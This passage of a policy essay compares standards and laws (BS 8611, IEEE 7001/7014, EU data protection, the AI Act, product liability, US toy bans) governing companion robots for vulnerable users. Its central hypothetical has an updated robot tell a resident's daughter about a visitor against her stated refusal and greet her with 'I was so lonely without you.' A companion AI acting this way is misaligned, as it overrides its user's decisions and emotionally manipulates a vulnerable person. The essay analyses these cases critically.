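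BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is much more useful on this subject. It treats ethical harm the way engineers treat other hazards, by listing the hazards, estimating the risks and reducing them. The hazards it lists include deception (intended or not), making a robot needlessly human-like, and addiction to robots. A designer who followed it would have to record that a robot saying "I missed you" may mislead a resident with dementia, and then remove the line or justify it. Because BS 8611 is only guidance, two companies could follow it conscientiously and decide differently about the same greeting.

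The 2021 standard IEEE 7001 sets testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documents and training material. At level 3, the user can ask why the robot has just done something and get a short answer, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do in another situation. Level 4 would suit Ruth well, because she could ask, "What will you tell Helen if I don't eat lunch?" The standard doesn't cover whether the robot's policy is a good one, and knowing how a robot works does not prevent a user from becoming attached to it.

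IEEE 7014 (2024) covers emulated empathy, meaning technology that detects, responds to or simulates emotions. Of the four, it is the most closely related to the disputes over emotional deception and attachment. Under it, makers have to justify a robot's show of sympathy from design through to use. Like the British guide, it mostly shapes how a company reaches its decisions.

None of these documents lists sentences a robot must not say. That may be wise, since a retired actress and a confused widow can take the same sentence very differently. But a company can't use a certificate under any of them to show that its robot's expressions of affection are harmless.

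### One robot and one software update

Suppose Ruth's home is in the EU and has bought her a tabletop robot that its maker sells as a companion, not as a medical device. The robot judges her mood from her face and voice. It has learned that she doesn't want anyone told about her visitors. One night the maker installs an update. The next day the robot repeats its reminders more often, tells Helen that a friend came to tea, and greets Ruth with "I was so lonely without you."

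Data protection law protects Ruth best. Her value profile is personal data, and parts of it concern her health. She can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and complain to the data protection authority. Telling Helen about the friend needs a legal basis, and an update that erased Ruth's refusal does not provide one, but Ruth would have to find out what had happened before she could complain.

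The mood reading is covered too. The care home already has to tell her about it, and from December 2027 the maker will have the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The robot would then need a new assessment after any change that affected its compliance, unless the maker had planned the change and described it in the original assessment. A broader description could therefore exempt more changes.

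The law barely covers the other two changes. No rule limits reminders or requires anyone to tell Ruth that the robot's priorities have changed. The Machinery Regulation requires records of new safety software versions to be kept for five years, but this robot may not count as machinery, and its greeting is not safety software. Only the ban on exploiting vulnerable people could apply to the greeting, but that ban concerns significant harm, which one sad sentence will not cause.

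| Change after the update | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Helen about a visitor | Data protection law | No specific rule in the AI companion law |
| Reads Ruth's mood from her face | Notice now, high-risk duties from December 2027 | No specific rule in the AI companion law |
| Repeats reminders more often | None unless it causes serious harm | None |
| Says it was lonely | None unless it causes serious harm | A notice that it is not human |
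| Starts with new priorities | No duty to tell her | No duty to tell her |

If a software update to a robot injures its user, she may have a claim for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and holds makers responsible for faults caused by their own updates. The damage it covers includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Depression diagnosed by a doctor could therefore qualify, but grief over the loss of a companion robot's familiar behaviour probably could not.

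The same law would do little if the company closed. Yang and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had enacted a right to repair companion robots, and that the European right to move one's data to another company was still technically underdeveloped. Ruth could ask for her profile in a standard format, but perhaps no other robot could read it.

Most of these gaps would close if makers had to keep each user's refusals through every update, describe changed priorities in plain words, and let the home return to the previous version for a month. These duties don't require anyone to decide whether a robot's affection is deceptive. A company could test automatically before each release whether an update keeps users' refusals, since a refusal such as "do not tell Helen about visitors" is a fixed rule.

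### Bans, certificates and lighter rules

Supporters of the toy bans mostly defend them as a pause. The California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* argues that these toys lack proper safeguards for the children they are marketed to. The children also can't judge the risk. A ban is simple to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a toy holds conversations but can't test every conversation it might hold.

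The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban is too broad because it would keep potentially beneficial technology from children and discourage investment. This objection has force, because even a maker that fixed every fault in its toy could not sell it until the ban ended. Children who practised social skills with a robot at home, as some of Moxie's users did, perhaps have the most to lose.

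The pause is most useful if someone uses it to find out which toys are safe, but New York's lawmakers may know little more about that in 2032 than they do now. The Toy Association's summary of an earlier version of the state's bill mentions a committee to study the long-term effects on children, but the final text does not include one. It also has no exception for research. A laboratory prototype may not count as a consumer toy, but a cautious university lawyer could well advise against building one.

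A ban is much harder to defend for adults, because it would take ElliQ away from people like Anthony Niemiec, who can decide for themselves.

Certification would let good robots be sold and keep bad ones off the market, but an adaptive robot changes after it is tested. ElliQ's maker updates it every three or four weeks, so if an outside assessment took three months, the company would release three or four new versions in that time. The robot would also learn different things about each user. A workable certificate would have to cover the behaviors that stay fixed, such as making emergency calls, saying goodbye and honoring refusals. The maker would have to retest these behaviors after every update, and an outside body would have to check a sample. The slow progress of the European standards suggests that even this would take years.

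The case for lighter rules starts with the cost of compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were largely cosmetic and bought time. Heavy duties favour large companies, and when a small company runs out of money, its users lose their companion robots, as Embodied's users did. Opponents of California's ban included the state's retailers and the Civil Justice Association of California, according to the California State Assembly.

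Lighter rules work best where buyers can judge a product and stop using it. An active 70-year-old who buys a robot can return it within the month. Ruth did not choose her robot, may not notice when it changes, and will already depend on it by then. It is therefore sensible to base legal duties more on this difference than on the user's age or the type of machine. Few duties should apply to a robot that a capable adult buys and controls, and firm ones to a robot that somebody else has placed in the room of a person who can't easily refuse it. Existing laws rarely make this distinction, and most apply according to the purpose the maker states for the product.
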